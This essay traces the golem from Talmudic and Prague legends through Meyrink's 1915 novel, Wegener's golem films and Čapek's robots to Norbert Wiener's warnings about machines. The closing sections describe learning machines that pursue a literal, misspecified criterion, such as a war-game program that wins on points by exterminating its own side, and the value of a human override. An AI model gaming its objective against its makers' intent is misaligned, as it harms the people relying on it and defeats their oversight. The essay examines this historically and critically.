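# Meyrink's The Golem, Wegener's Der Golem and the imagery of artificial intelligence

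## The golem legend and Meyrink's novel

A golem, in Jewish tradition, is a human figure of clay or earth that comes to life through sacred words and usually cannot speak. Two German works made the figure famous far beyond that tradition: Gustav Meyrink's novel *Der Golem* (1915) and Paul Wegener's silent film *Der Golem, wie er in die Welt kam* (1920). From the 1960s on, writers on computers and artificial intelligence, including the mathematician Norbert Wiener, compared the golem to powerful machines that people might fail to control. Critics often credit the novel and the film jointly with the image behind that comparison, a clay servant that turns on its makers.

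Meyrink's novel doesn't deserve most of the credit it gets for the image of the golem as a servant that causes disaster. His golem takes no orders, and nobody has to deactivate it. Stories about such servants were already old by 1915, and several versions differed on what a golem is for and how it goes wrong.

### From silent man to growing servant

The word *golem* occurs once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139, where it means something unformed. Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, wrote the main part of the encyclopedia entry republished online as Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*. He cites a Talmudic legend in which Adam is a golem during his first hours, when he has a body but no soul.

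The Talmud also has an artificial man, though the Aramaic text calls him simply "a man". Sefaria's *Robot*, a short online page of Jewish sources, includes an English version. The sage Rava creates the man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. When the man doesn't answer him, Zeira concludes that one of the sages must have made him and tells him to return to his dust. The man does no work and no harm, and his silence matters only because it shows Zeira that he is artificial.

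Among Jewish pietists in Germany in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, "golem" became the fixed name for such a creature, and making one became a ritual. The participants took earth from virgin soil, shaped a figure, and walked around it reciting combinations of letters with the secret name of God. Walking the other way and reciting the letters in reverse undid the work. Scholem stresses that the early sources mention no practical use for the golem. The mystics wanted the experience itself, which was the culmination of a long course of study. The idea of a golem that does housework came later, and Scholem finds the first such legends among German Jews in the fifteenth century.

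In some stories, the maker brings the golem to life by writing the Hebrew word *emet* ("truth") on its forehead or on an amulet. The word is spelled alef, mem, tav. To stop the golem, he rubs out the alef, which leaves *met* ("dead"). In other stories, he brings the golem to life by putting a slip bearing a holy name in its mouth, and stops it by pulling the slip out.

The golem became dangerous in the legend when it became a servant. Christoph Arnold, a Christian German poet, described it in a letter that the scholar Johann Christoph Wagenseil published in 1674. Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, a history of the figure from the Enlightenment to AI, treats the letter as the template for the story people know today. Arnold wrote that Jews in Poland make a silent man of clay to help in the house. It is very small at first but grows a little every day, until it is stronger than the people it works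 for, and out of fear they remove the alef. A certain Rabbi Elias waited too long and could no longer reach the word, so he tricked the golem into bending down by giving it an order about a pair of boots. When he removed the alef, the golem turned back into clay, which fell on the rabbi and crushed him.

Scholars identify this Elias with Rabbi Eliyahu of Chelm, who died in 1583. His descendant Jacob Emden also told the story in the eighteenth century, but in his version the golem merely slaps its maker. Emden and his father took golems seriously enough to discuss whether one could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer, and they decided that it could not.

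The story of the growing servant may not be entirely Jewish in origin. Gelbin doubts the common assumption that it comes from centuries of Yiddish popular storytelling, and thinks Christian authors supplied at least part of it and Jewish writers later reclaimed it. The printed record fits this view. But decades before Arnold's letter was published, the Jewish scholar Joseph Solomon Delmedigo reported that everyone was telling legends about golem servants. Arnold was therefore probably recording a story that Jews told, though he may have slanted it.

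### Prague, and the forgotten slip

Jakob Grimm retold the story briefly in 1808. *How the Golem Came to Prague* (Dekel and Gurley, 2013) describes how it then lost its connection to Chelm. The story had been told about various rabbis in various towns, but now it had hardly any names or places in it. Jewish writers then set it in Prague and made it about the city's most famous rabbi.

The rabbi in the Prague legend is Judah Loew ben Bezalel, also known in Jewish tradition as the Maharal, who died in 1609. No writing by Loew or his contemporaries mentions a golem, according to Humanities' *Golem Revival* (2008). Lüdicke, in *Legendary Prague*, a chapter in the Jewish Museum Berlin's golem catalogue, writes that Loew was first credited with one two hundred years after his death. Scholem guessed that the legend moved from Chelm to Prague in the second half of the eighteenth century. Dekel and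 Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, trace the earliest known written version to a picaresque novel that Seligmann Kohn published in 1834. An older oral tradition in Prague is possible.

By 1847, on Dekel and Gurley's dating, Leopold Weisel had given the Prague story its near-canonical form in *Sippurim*, a popular anthology of Bohemian Jewish tales. Weisel, a physician, offered a rational explanation of the legend. In Gelbin's translation, he describes Loew as "a skilled mechanic who made himself an automaton". The idea that the golem was a machine therefore predates both the novel and the film by about seventy years.

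The best-known Prague story involves a different accident from the one in Chelm. Every Friday evening Loew takes the slip with the holy name out of the golem's mouth so that his servant will rest on the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets. In the milder versions he only fears that the golem will profane the Sabbath. In others it runs wild through the streets until he catches it and pulls out the slip, which makes it collapse.

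People who retell the legend often conflate these two accidents, although they have little in common. In Chelm the animating word works as well on the last day as on the first, and the golem still bends down when told to, but it has grown too large. No single day's delay does harm, yet by the time the rabbi acts, stopping the golem kills him. The Prague golem is no stronger on the fatal Friday than it was on Thursday, and the slip is within easy reach. Loew has a sound procedure but forgets it once, and when he remembers, he can stop the golem without being hurt. An owner could avoid the first accident by acting early, while preventing the second requires a safeguard that doesn't depend on one man's memory. Neither golem resents its master or misunderstands what he wants.

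In the last addition to the legend before Meyrink, the golem became a hero. Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, published a book about Loew's golem in Piotrków in 1909 (Gelbin gives 1908) and passed it off as an old manuscript by Loew's son-in-law. He had made up its stories, about twenty in all. In them, Loew creates the golem to defend the Jews of Prague against the blood libel, the accusation that Jews murdered Christians for ritual purposes. Jewish Virtual Library connects the book with a wave of such accusations in the 1890s and calls the link between golem and blood libel a purely modern literary invention. Chaim Bloch reworked Rosenberg's tales in German, Wegener's film used much of the same material, and many people now believe that the golem was the protector of the ghetto from the start.

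Some people still believe that Loew's golem existed. *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* (Leiman, 2010) examines six "proofs" of the golem that an anonymous contributor sent to a rabbinic journal. The contributor was answering a rabbi in Brooklyn who had reportedly claimed that Rosenberg was the first to credit Loew with a golem. The rabbi was wrong on that point, since Kohn had done so seventy-five years before Rosenberg, but Rosenberg did invent the golem's mission.

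### Meyrink's stranger

Golems were in fashion when Meyrink started writing. Rudolf Lothar had published a volume of golem stories in 1900 and Arthur Holitscher a golem play in 1908. The golem in such works was nearly always the helpful one of the later Prague tradition. Meyrink, born in Vienna in 1868, had been a banker in Prague and was deeply involved in occultism. He was not Jewish, although some contemporaries said he was. His novel ran as a serial in the periodical *Die Weißen Blätter* from December 1913 to August 1914, and the Leipzig publisher Kurt Wolff brought it out as a book in 1915. Hugo Steiner-Prag made lithographs for it.

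The novel was a great success, though it probably sold somewhat fewer than the 200,000-plus copies usually reported for 1915 alone. Wolff also issued it as the first volume of Meyrink's collected works, and the title page of that edition numbers its copies as the 120th to the 150th thousand. The copyright line reads 1915, but that is the year of first publication and does not date the printing, and a collected edition normally comes after the ordinary one. If the total had reached only 150,000 by then, sales of 200,000 are believable over several years but hard to believe in the first.

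The book opens with an unnamed man in bed, half asleep. He has been reading a life of the Buddha, and he keeps thinking about a sentence in it about a crow and a stone that looked like a piece of fat. His senses separate from his body. The next moment he is Athanasius Pernath, a gem cutter and restorer of antiques, standing in a courtyard in the Prague ghetto where he feels at home. He dimly remembers once picking up the wrong hat, with Pernath's name in gold letters in the lining. Nearly all of the rest of the book is his dream of Pernath's life.

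Pernath, who is about forty, cannot remember his youth. He overhears from friends that he was once insane, and that a doctor used hypnosis to wall off the illness along with the memories. Before he learns this, a stranger comes to his room. The man says nothing, keeps his hat on, and hands Pernath an old book whose ornamental letter "I" needs repair. The chapter is headed "Ibbur", which Meyrink explains as the impregnation of the soul. After the visitor leaves, Pernath cannot recall any of his features. When he tries to act out the man's entrance, his body moves involuntarily. He stumbles forward as if about to fall, and feels on himself a beardless face with prominent cheekbones and slanting eyes. He decides that the stranger is like a photographic negative, a hollow mould that he can know only by slipping inside it.

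Over a bowl of punch with friends, Pernath learns that this is the golem. The puppeteer Zwakh recognises the description and tells what he knows, beginning with a short account of the old legend. In the seventeenth century, a rabbi made an artificial man to ring the synagogue bells and do rough work. (Synagogues have no bells, so the legend was garbled at some point before it reached Zwakh.) A magic slip behind the creature's teeth gave it a dull, half-conscious life, and only by day. One evening, the rabbi forgot to take the slip out before the night prayer. The golem raged through the dark streets and smashed whatever it met, until the rabbi threw himself in its way and destroyed the slip.

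The novel includes the Prague accident, but the shutdown is nightly rather than on the Sabbath, and Zwakh does not name the rabbi. Meyrink puts the whole account in the German forms for hearsay, equivalent to "is said to have", and Zwakh himself attaches no importance to it. He says he cannot tell where the legend comes from, but he is sure that something which cannot die haunts this quarter of the city and is somehow connected with the legend.

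Zwakh then says that about every thirty-three years a complete stranger walks through the ghetto from the direction of the Altschulgasse. He is beardless, with a yellow face of what Zwakh calls a Mongolian type, and wears faded, old-fashioned clothes. He always walks with a stumbling gait. Sometimes he turns a corner and vanishes, and some people swear that they saw him grow smaller as he came towards them. Zwakh once met him in a passageway and could not move for an instant. The stranger is rumoured to live in a room with a barred window and no door. Sixty-six years before Zwakh tells the story, a man let himself down on a rope to look in, but the rope broke.

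Zwakh offers several explanations without choosing between them. A mental epidemic may run through the Jewish quarter once in every generation and produce the outline of somebody who lived there centuries ago. Or the unchanging thoughts that build up in the ghetto may discharge like lightning after a sultry day, and the ghost that appears is a symbol of the *Massenseele*, the shared mind of the people who live there. Schemajah Hillel, the learned archivist who lives in Pernath's building, has suggested to Zwakh that the stranger is the thought the medieval rabbi had before he gave it a clay body, and that it returns whenever the stars stand as they did then. Hillel's late wife also met the golem, and was certain that she had seen her own soul.

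On any of these accounts, the elements of the servant story are missing. Nobody commands this golem, and it has no slip in its mouth and no living maker responsible for stopping it. If anyone gets an order in the scene with the book, it is Pernath. The harm the golem does is limited to dread and a moment's paralysis. When Zwakh later bursts in with the news that the golem is about again and that, as always, it has begun with a murder, only ghetto gossip ties the killing to the golem. The victim is a corrupt insurance director, and the police have already arrested a boy from the house.

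Pernath causes the only golem panic that the reader sees at first hand. He follows a trapdoor into the tunnels under the ghetto and climbs up into a bare room with a barred window, which he slowly realises is the room without a door. Freezing, he puts on some ancient clothes from the corner and sits up until dawn, staring at a tarot card that has swollen into a figure with his own face. In the morning two old women see him at the window and run away screaming. When he gets out into the street, still in the old clothes, a frightened crowd takes the harmless man for a golem, chases him with sticks and very nearly beats him.

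Hillel tells Pernath to take the visitor as a sign of the awakening of the dead through the innermost life of the spirit. The rest of the plot fits this reading better than Zwakh's. Pernath gradually recovers his past. On Christmas Eve, with his house on fire, he slides down a rope past a lit window, sees Hillel and Hillel's daughter Mirjam inside, and falls, clutching at a stone as smooth as a piece of fat. The narrator, who has been dreaming, wakes in a hotel less than an hour after he fell asleep. He had in fact taken the wrong hat in the cathedral that day. When he goes looking for its owner, he learns that the old stone bridge, which fell in Pernath's time, collapsed thirty-three years ago. The golem appears at the same interval, and the match looks deliberate, with the narrator as the stranger who arrives this time. He finally finds Pernath in a garden above the city, with Mirjam still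 young beside him, and sees that Pernath's face is almost identical to his own.

### The golem as an image of the Jew

Gelbin argues that Meyrink's description of the golem, a ghost with a yellow face that embodies the mind of the ghetto, together with Steiner-Prag's pictures, presented it as the "Eastern Jew", the stereotype of the poor, foreign-looking Jew from Poland or Russia. The novel appeared in the middle of the First World War, and she thinks it captured a feeling that modernity was about to end in catastrophe and made the Jew the symbol of that catastrophe. She places it in a line of German works that goes back to the Romantics. In 1812 Achim von Arnim, Grimm's publisher, wrote a story in which a rabbi makes a female golem as the heroine's double. The double is lustful and deceitful, in the image of her greedy Jewish maker.

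The German text contains the wording Gelbin relies on, and the surrounding chapters give her argument more support than it needs. In the second chapter, "Tag", Pernath sorts the Jewish faces in his street into tribes which, he says, feel a secret disgust for one another. He finds the red-haired type the most repulsive. The junk dealer Wassertrum has round fish eyes and a split lip, and seems to him a human spider. Zentraleuropa digital's *Gustav Meyrink* page, part of a University of Vienna collection for teaching German literature, lists this chapter under antisemitism and fascism. In the chapter "Prag", Pernath's neighbours remind him of the golem, which turned to a lump of clay as soon as someone took the word from its mouth. He thinks they too would drop lifeless if someone wiped some trivial wish or pointless habit from their brains.

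The same passage gives some support to a quite different reading. The unsigned arts section of the Jewish Virtual Library's entry reads the novel as an allegory of how the pressures of modern society reduce human beings to automata, without reference to race. In a speech that fits this reading, the musician Prokop recalls watching scraps of paper blow round an empty square, and wonders whether a similar wind might move all living creatures while they believe in their own free will. But when the novel compares people to a golem with its word removed, those people are the Jews in Pernath's street, so the allegory about modern man relies there on the stereotype Gelbin identifies.

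A better defense of Meyrink starts with his characters. Hillel, the wisest person in the book, is a Jew, and the dreamer's last sight of happiness is Pernath with a Jewish wife. The ugly descriptions come from Pernath, whose sanity is in doubt, or from the student Charousek, who is consumed by hatred of Wassertrum. Pernath, who resembles an old French nobleman, also feels the golem's face growing on himself. All this makes the book stranger than an antisemitic tract, but it does not clear the book of antisemitism. Pernath admires Hillel for his noble forehead and Mirjam for features built on proportions lost for thousands of years, so even when he praises Jews he judges their character and ancestry by their faces. Gelbin's argument seems right about the stranger's looks and what they would have suggested to German readers in 1915. It explains less well why meeting him begins Pernath's cure.

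At least one Jewish reader objected to Meyrink's novel as soon as it came out. In 1915 Scholem, still in his teens, wrote a poem lamenting what Meyrink had made of the golem. Gelbin mentions the poem in half a sentence without quoting it, so it is unclear from that account exactly what Scholem objected to. Scholem remained interested in the golem, and in 1965 he named an Israeli computer after it.

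## Wegener's film and the servant that runs amok

Wegener's film, which opened in Berlin on 29 October 1920, contains the disaster missing from Meyrink's novel. The golem throws a man off a tower, sets the ghetto on fire and drags a young woman by her hair. A jealous assistant and a demon cause nearly all of this damage, though people often describe it as a servant's revolt.

Wegener, a star of the Berlin stage, wrote the script with Henrik Galeen, directed the film with Carl Boese and played the golem himself. No German print from the time survives. According to Fromholzer (2025), in *Paul Wegener, Der Golem, wie er in die Welt kam*, the restored version goes back to a negative recut and shortened for the American release of 1921. The wording of the intertitles therefore varies between editions.

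### The chain of events

Loew reads in the stars that disaster threatens the Jews of Prague. The emperor then decrees that they must leave the ghetto before the moon changes. In the English intertitles printed in German History in Documents and Images' *Paul Wegener, The Golem*, the emperor accuses them of crucifying Christ, ignoring Christian feasts, seeking their neighbours' wealth and blood, and practising black magic. In this version, Loew responds to an accusation of black magic by using magic, but the German title card that Fromholzer quotes lacks that charge.

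Loew's golem follows the design of a Thessalonian sorcerer of classical times, according to an intertitle transcribed in Grand Lodge of British Columbia and Yukon's *Der Golem (1920)*. It lives for as long as it wears an amulet containing the animating word, which the demon Astaroth guards. Loew waits until Venus enters Libra, draws a circle of fire around himself and his assistant, and forces the demon to yield the word. A mask with staring eyes floats out of the dark and breathes smoke, and the letters AEMAET, a spelling of *emet*, emerge from the smoke. Fromholzer points out that, unlike the golem-makers of Jewish tradition, nobody in this scene calls on God.

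At first the golem chops wood, does the shopping and works the bellows. Loew then takes it to the imperial court, where the emperor wants to see more marvels. Loew conjures up moving pictures of the wandering Israelites and warns the courtiers not to laugh. They laugh anyway when Ahasverus, the Wandering Jew of Christian legend, appears. The palace begins to collapse, the golem holds up the ceiling, and the emperor pardons the Jews. German History in Documents and Images describes the pardon as an act of gratitude after the rescue. The film critic Siegfried Kracauer, in a passage that Fromholzer quotes, has the emperor agree to it beforehand, in return for being rescued.

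Back in the ghetto the golem starts to behave oddly, and Loew takes the amulet out. He reads only afterwards that when Uranus enters the house of the planets, Astaroth will reclaim his instrument, and the lifeless clay will turn against its master. While Loew is at the thanksgiving service, his assistant finds the knight Florian, who delivered the decree, in the room of Loew's daughter Miriam. The assistant, who loves Miriam himself, puts the amulet back and tells the golem to seize Florian. The golem throws Florian to his death, starts the fire and goes off with Miriam. It then breaks open the ghetto gate and finds children playing outside. It picks up a small blonde girl, who offers it an apple and then, out of curiosity, pulls the amulet off its chest.

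*Der Golem freut sich über seinen Riesenerfolg* (Hölzer 2017), a study of Wegener's first golem film, agrees with Fromholzer that Loew stops the golem before the assistant restarts it. Neither plot summary includes the warning about Astaroth, so the evidence for that step is the intertitle.

### Who is at fault

The emperor creates the danger that makes a golem seem necessary. Loew's motives are mostly good. In a book he published to accompany the film, Wegener wrote that Loew acted out of love for his oppressed people as well as curiosity about black magic. Loew's mistake is to seize a power from its keeper and use it before he knows the conditions attached to it.

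Wegener's Loew notices the trouble early and removes the amulet in time, whereas the Loew of the Prague legend forgot to remove the slip one Friday. The story would have ended there if nobody else had known how to use the amulet. But Loew's assistant had watched the whole procedure, and Loew left the figure and the amulet within the assistant's reach.

The assistant has access to the golem and misuses it for a private purpose that its owner would never have approved. That explains why the golem is awake and why it goes after Florian. It doesn't explain the killing, because the assistant had only asked for a capture, and it certainly doesn't explain the attack on Miriam. The film attributes both to possession by Astaroth, who has taken back his instrument and now directs it.

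The two failures need different precautions. A locked cupboard would have stopped the assistant, but it would not have helped against Astaroth if Loew himself had put the amulet back at the wrong hour, since a loyal user is no protection once the tool obeys someone else. Astaroth still needed the assistant to put the amulet in, because without it the golem would have stayed a lump of clay whatever the position of the planets.

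To rebel, the golem would have to want something for itself and defy its master to get it. There is some evidence that it does. It smells a rose that someone hands it, feels drawn to Miriam, and becomes difficult before anybody misuses it. *Narratives of transgression, from Jewish folktales to German cinema* (Gelbin, 2003) calls it increasingly disobedient and refers to its rebellion. But the warning about Uranus explains the odd behaviour at least as well, and it is the explanation the film gives on a title card. The golem's own wishes are easiest to see at the gate, where it lifts up a child after its rage has passed and while nobody is giving it orders. Wegener wrote in his book that it smiled for the first time at this moment.

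Short summaries of the film tend to leave this out. The one on German History in Documents and Images omits both the assistant who restarts the golem and the return of Astaroth, the demon who takes it over. In that version, Loew discovers that he cannot control the golem, and it rampages until the girl stops it. The summary twice compares the story to *Frankenstein* and draws a lesson about the unpredictability of innovation. Without the assistant's act and Astaroth's return, the story supports almost no other lesson.

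### Did Wegener adapt Meyrink?

The plots of Wegener's film and Meyrink's novel have almost nothing in common, as Hölzer and Fromholzer both recognise, though writers often name the novel as the film's source. The dates of Wegener's earlier work further weaken that claim.

Wegener made three golem films. The first, *Der Golem*, premiered on 15 January 1915 and is set in modern times. Workmen digging a well find the clay figure in a buried vault and sell it to Aron, a Jewish antiques dealer. He finds the animating spell in an old book, puts it in the capsule on the figure's chest and makes the golem his servant. When it pumps the bellows of his forge so hard that he fears for the building, he pulls the capsule out. Later he orders it to keep his daughter Lydia from leaving the house to meet a count. She flirts with it, it throws itself on her, and she accidentally knocks out the capsule while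 pushing the golem away. After she escapes, a scholar who comes to the shop puts the capsule back and cannot restrain the golem. It wanders through the night, marvelling at roses, stars and its own reflection, then follows Lydia to a masked ball. The count pushes it off a tower, and he and Lydia marry.

The golem in the 1915 film comes closer to having a will of its own than the one in the 1920 film. But its last order was to keep Lydia at home, and nobody had cancelled it, so the chase is partly obedience. A second person restarts the golem after someone has stopped it, as also happens in the 1920 film. In 1915 he acts out of curiosity, while for the 1920 film Wegener and Galeen gave the role to a jealous man and added the demon.

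German History in Documents and Images' *The Golem 1915* suggests that the serial version of Meyrink's novel probably inspired this first film. Hölzer argues against this from the small part that the golem plays in the novel, but her dating of the screenplay is a better argument. She examined two typescripts, and the later one bears the handwritten date "Dez. 1913", the month in which the serial began. She places the other earlier that year, and a rough outline before it. If the date is right, Wegener and Galeen had finished their story by the time readers were seeing Meyrink's first instalment. Someone could have added the date afterwards from memory, but Hölzer has good reason to think that the actress Lyda Salmonova used this copy during the shoot in 1914.

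Gelbin's 2003 essay reversed the claim and proposed that Wegener's early films inspired Meyrink. The golem film reached cinemas five months after the novel's serialization ended, so it can't have inspired the book. *Der Student von Prag* (1913), in which Wegener played a student who sells his reflection, is a possible source, since Meyrink's novel is also set in Prague and features a double.

Wegener said he heard the legend in Prague while making *Der Student von Prag*. He probably did, but he already knew of a golem from Arthur Holitscher's play *Der Golem*, in which, Fromholzer reports, he was in line to star in 1908. Holitscher's golem talks, longs to be human, defies the rabbi and finally tears off the scroll that keeps it alive. This is the rebellious servant that people look for in Wegener's film. The play was never staged. One explanation is that Wegener refused to stand silent for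 a whole act, which is odd because he later played a mute golem three times. Holitscher later accused him of plagiarism. Hölzer rejects the charge, and the plots do differ, but the golem that awakens to feeling through the daughter of the house seems to be something Wegener remembered from the play.

Gelbin, in her later history of the figure, argues that the plot of the 1920 film, set in old Prague, largely follows Chaim Bloch's German reworking of Yudl Rosenberg's invented tales. The dates just about allow this. *Der Prager Golem* (Bloch, 1920) is marked as the third to the sixth thousand, so an earlier printing must have existed, and the film opened only at the end of October. But Wegener's 1914 film already had the golem doing housework, the Jewish girl with a Christian nobleman, and the rampage. According to his biographer Kai Möller, Wegener had wanted to film the historical legend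 then too, but the production company refused to pay for a costume picture. The golem of the first film does not defend Jews against Christians. Bloch may well have supplied that mission, although his golem fights the blood libel and Wegener's fights an expulsion. The magic show at court has other precedents. Faust conjures up figures for an emperor in the old German chapbook, and Loew does so in Alois Jirásek's Czech tales.

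### A body and a city

Wegener's golem is instantly recognisable, whereas Pernath can't even recall the face of the golem in Meyrink's novel. Wegener wore thick-soled shoes to gain height, huge gloves to enlarge his hands, a broad belt and a star-shaped capsule on his chest. His heavy, square-cut wig imitated the hair of Egyptian kings. The sculptor Rudolf Belling made a matching clay figure for the scenes before the golem wakes. Wegener believed that the camera worked like a microscope and that film acting needed calm, simple movements, so he played the part slowly and with very little expression. The University of Wuppertal's *The Golem; a myth takes over the cinema screen* observes that a mute character also suited silent film.

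The literary scholar Mia Spiro, whom Fromholzer quotes, connects the golem's stiff walk with soldiers who came home from the First World War injured or with artificial limbs. Audiences in 1920 may have seen it that way. But the walk predates the war, since the 1913 script already has the golem moving slowly, like cumbersome machinery. Wegener came closer to imagining the golem as a machine in that script than in anything the golem does.

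Wegener's book gives the golem the head of a Tatar or Mongol, with slanting eyes and sharp cheekbones. The description could also fit Meyrink's stranger, but Wegener need not have taken it from the novel. Critics described his own face in the same terms, and he looked much the same in the first film.

The sets are more likely to have drawn on Meyrink's novel. Hans Poelzig, the architect who had just built the Großes Schauspielhaus theatre in Berlin, designed a ghetto of leaning gables, pointed arches and façades that seem to have grown. The sets, dramatic lighting and exaggerated gestures made the film a leading example of Expressionist cinema, a German style of about 1920 that used distorted sets, light and acting to show states of mind. Wegener said the set was not Prague but a poem of a city. Poelzig had looked at old German towns such as Rothenburg, but the Jewish Museum Berlin suggests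 that he and the sculptor Marlene Moeschke, who worked on the sets with him, may also have had in mind Meyrink's passages about the ghostly fellowship of the ghetto's houses. Poelzig said he wanted his houses to *mauscheln* with one another, using a derogatory German word for talking like a Jew. *Horror and Magic* (Lüdicke, 2016) wrongly calls the ghetto the first three-dimensional set in film history that actors could walk into. D. W. Griffith had built a full-size Babylon for *Intolerance* in 1916.

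Critics still disagree about whether the film is antisemitic. Those who think so point to the ending, where a blonde Christian child stops the golem after the whole Jewish community could not. Gelbin replies that the film avoids the most common slander, that Jews rule through money, because it is Florian who bribes the ghetto's gatekeeper to get in.

### Full houses, and Frankenstein

The first film was a hit, and a Berlin newspaper reported its hundredth showing within ten days of the premiere. Only fragments of it survive. Wegener followed it in 1917 with a comedy, *Der Golem und die Tänzerin*, now lost, in which he plays himself and dresses as the golem to get into a dancer's home. The third film did better than either. It sold out its premiere at the Ufa-Palast am Zoo in Berlin and played to full houses for two months. In New York in 1921 it ran for sixteen weeks at the Criterion Theater,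 the longest run at a single cinema that year. Nobody seems to have recorded how many tickets it sold, but it showed many people outside Germany what a golem looked like.

There is little documented evidence that Wegener's film shaped James Whale's *Frankenstein* (1931), though film historians often say it did. Karl Freund, who photographed Wegener's film, later worked on horror pictures at Universal, the studio that made *Frankenstein*, but Arthur Edeson photographed Whale's film. The long New York run gave people in the American film business every chance to see the golem, but it doesn't show that Whale did. Gelbin's 2003 essay states the influence as a fact and extends it to *King Kong*, but quotes nobody who worked on either film.

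Even so, the resemblances are strong. Both creatures are huge, slow and heavy-footed, and each meets a little girl who isn't afraid of him. Bryony Dixon, in a guide to silent films that Fromholzer cites, credits Wegener with the first monster that moves an audience because it is like a child. But Whale's creature throws the girl into a lake, where she drowns, while in Wegener's film it is the golem who doesn't survive the meeting. Wegener probably did influence how Whale's creature looks and moves, but Hollywood didn't need him for the story of a maker and his monster, which it already had from Mary Shelley's novel of 1818 and a film version of 1910.

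### Čapek's robots

In the year of Wegener's third film, the Czech writer Karel Čapek published *R.U.R.*, a play about a factory that makes artificial workers. He called them robots, from *robota*, the Czech word for forced labour, and credited his brother Josef with the name. The robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal. They rise up against the people who enslave them, kill all but one, and inherit the earth with the last human's blessing.

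Čapek himself said in a later interview, which Gelbin quotes, that "the Robot is the Golem made flesh by mass production". He said this after the play was finished, so it doesn't prove that he started from the legend, though a Czech author didn't need a German film to hear of it. The play and the film appeared within weeks of each other, so neither could have borrowed from the other.

His comparison also changes the golem a good deal. Loew makes one servant in an emergency, knows it personally and can stop it by hand. Čapek's manufacturers make robots in bulk because they are profitable and because armies want them, and no one can stop them all by hand. The robots revolt because they have come to want something different from what their owners want, without a jealous assistant or a demon to set them off.

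## Wiener's God &amp; Golem, Inc. and the machine that obeys literally

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about machines that do harm by carrying out their instructions exactly. Unlike Čapek's robots, these machines have no desires of their own. Wiener's fullest account of this danger is in *God & Golem, Inc.*, a short book published in 1964, the year he died.

Norbert Wiener gave the word "cybernetics" its present sense, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, according to his entry in the SF Encyclopedia. He also used the word as the title of his best-known book, published in 1948. Nemenyi (2023) regards his cybernetics as the richest philosophical discussion of the robot since Čapek. *God & Golem, Inc.* grew out of lectures at Yale and a seminar near Paris in 1962. It was widely read and reviewed, according to Hong's *Man and Machine in the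 1960s* (2004). The book discusses three subjects on which Wiener thought cybernetics touched religion: machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the joint work of people and machines.

The part on reproduction matters least for the warning. God made man in his own image, and Wiener asks what the image of a machine would be. His answer is a second machine that behaves the same way, whatever it looks like. To make one, an engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into both the original machine, whose insides he cannot see, and a set of simple, known circuits. Comparing the outputs gives a number for each circuit, which measures how much of that circuit's behaviour the original machine contains. He sets the dials on a bank of such circuits to those numbers, and the bank then behaves like the original.

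### The maker who lost at checkers

Wiener defined a learning machine as one that adjusts its own method to score better by a set criterion. His main example was a program for playing checkers (draughts) that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. Samuel explains in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that the program looked several moves ahead and scored each position it could reach. It then chose the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent would always make the reply that hurt it most. The score was a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces on each side. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features, but not the right weights. After eight or ten hours of play, the program was better at checkers than he was.

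Wiener uses made-up weights to show how learning changes such a program. If the program weights command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 9:4:4, a move that gains one unit of command scores 9 and a move that gains three units of mobility scores 12, so it chooses the second. After going over its past games, it might change the ratio to 10:3:2. The first move then scores 10 and the second 9, so it chooses the first. An opponent who has learned the program's earlier habits will find that his old tricks no longer work.

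Wiener concludes from Samuel's defeats that a maker does not necessarily foresee what his machine will do. He argues that Samuel would have beaten the program easily if he had foreseen all of its new habits. This doesn't quite follow, because a program can beat its author simply by calculating more moves than he can, even if none of its habits would surprise him. But Samuel still couldn't have told in time what such a program would do, which is enough to support Wiener's warning.

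The religious parallel is the contest between God and the Devil in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. The Devil is one of God's creatures, so the contest is a sham if God is all-powerful. Wiener asks whether any creator can play a real game against his own creature, and thinks Samuel's program shows that a limited creator can, because the creature may beat him.

Wiener overrated Samuel's checkers program, thinking that with a little more work it might begin to approach master level. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes how that impression arose. In 1962 the program won a single game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as a former champion of Connecticut, although he did not win that title until 1966. Nealey lost the game through a beginner's mistake, and in a rematch by post he won one game and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of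 the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. These results don't affect Wiener's premise, which required only a program that could beat Samuel. Wiener had already noted that Samuel was no expert and that he later learned to beat the program again.

### Two hundred pounds

A learning machine improves only by the criterion it has. Samuel's paper demonstrates this, though only as a technical remark. One term in the program's scoring favors having more pieces than the opponent. If the programmer reverses the sign of that term, nothing in the learning procedure would reveal the mistake, and the program plays "give-away" checkers, getting better at losing its pieces as it learns.

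Wiener's own illustration is "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. A sergeant-major back from India shows a working family a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner's last wish was for death. The father takes the paw and wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where his son works tells the parents that their son has died in an accident there. The company accepts no responsibility but offers them £200 in sympathy.

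The wish specifies a sum of money but not how it should arrive, so compensation for a dead son satisfies it as fully as an inheritance would. The father would have ruled that out if he had thought of it, but magic in such stories supplies "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". Wiener calls this literal-mindedness. The parents then wish their son back, and again the wish is granted too literally, because his ghost knocks at the door that night. Their last wish sends the ghost away without restoring their son.

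In Wiener's second example, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war. His *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) explains that the machine would have to learn from a war game, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably kill everybody first. Somebody has to write the game's rule for deciding who has won. If the rule awards victory on points, the machine will look for the policy that scores the most, even if that policy exterminates its own side. The programmer can prevent that particular result by making survival part of the definition of victory.

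The example would be weak if the only risk were an honest oversight, because survival seems too obvious to leave out. Wiener had a less innocent omission in mind. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so estimates of the damage were guesswork, and he thought that generals and missile companies had good reasons to guess low. Such people would leave survival out of their instructions, much as the father in "The Monkey's Paw" wished for £200 without asking that his son be kept safe.

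### Knowing when to stop

A badly worded order does little harm if the person who gave it can watch the results and cancel it. Wiener says people usually get what they want by checking their progress and correcting course. The danger grows when a machine makes the corrections internally and nobody can inspect them until it has finished. He would hate to be the first passenger in a car that steered itself by photoelectric cells, unless it had a handle he could grab when it headed for a tree.

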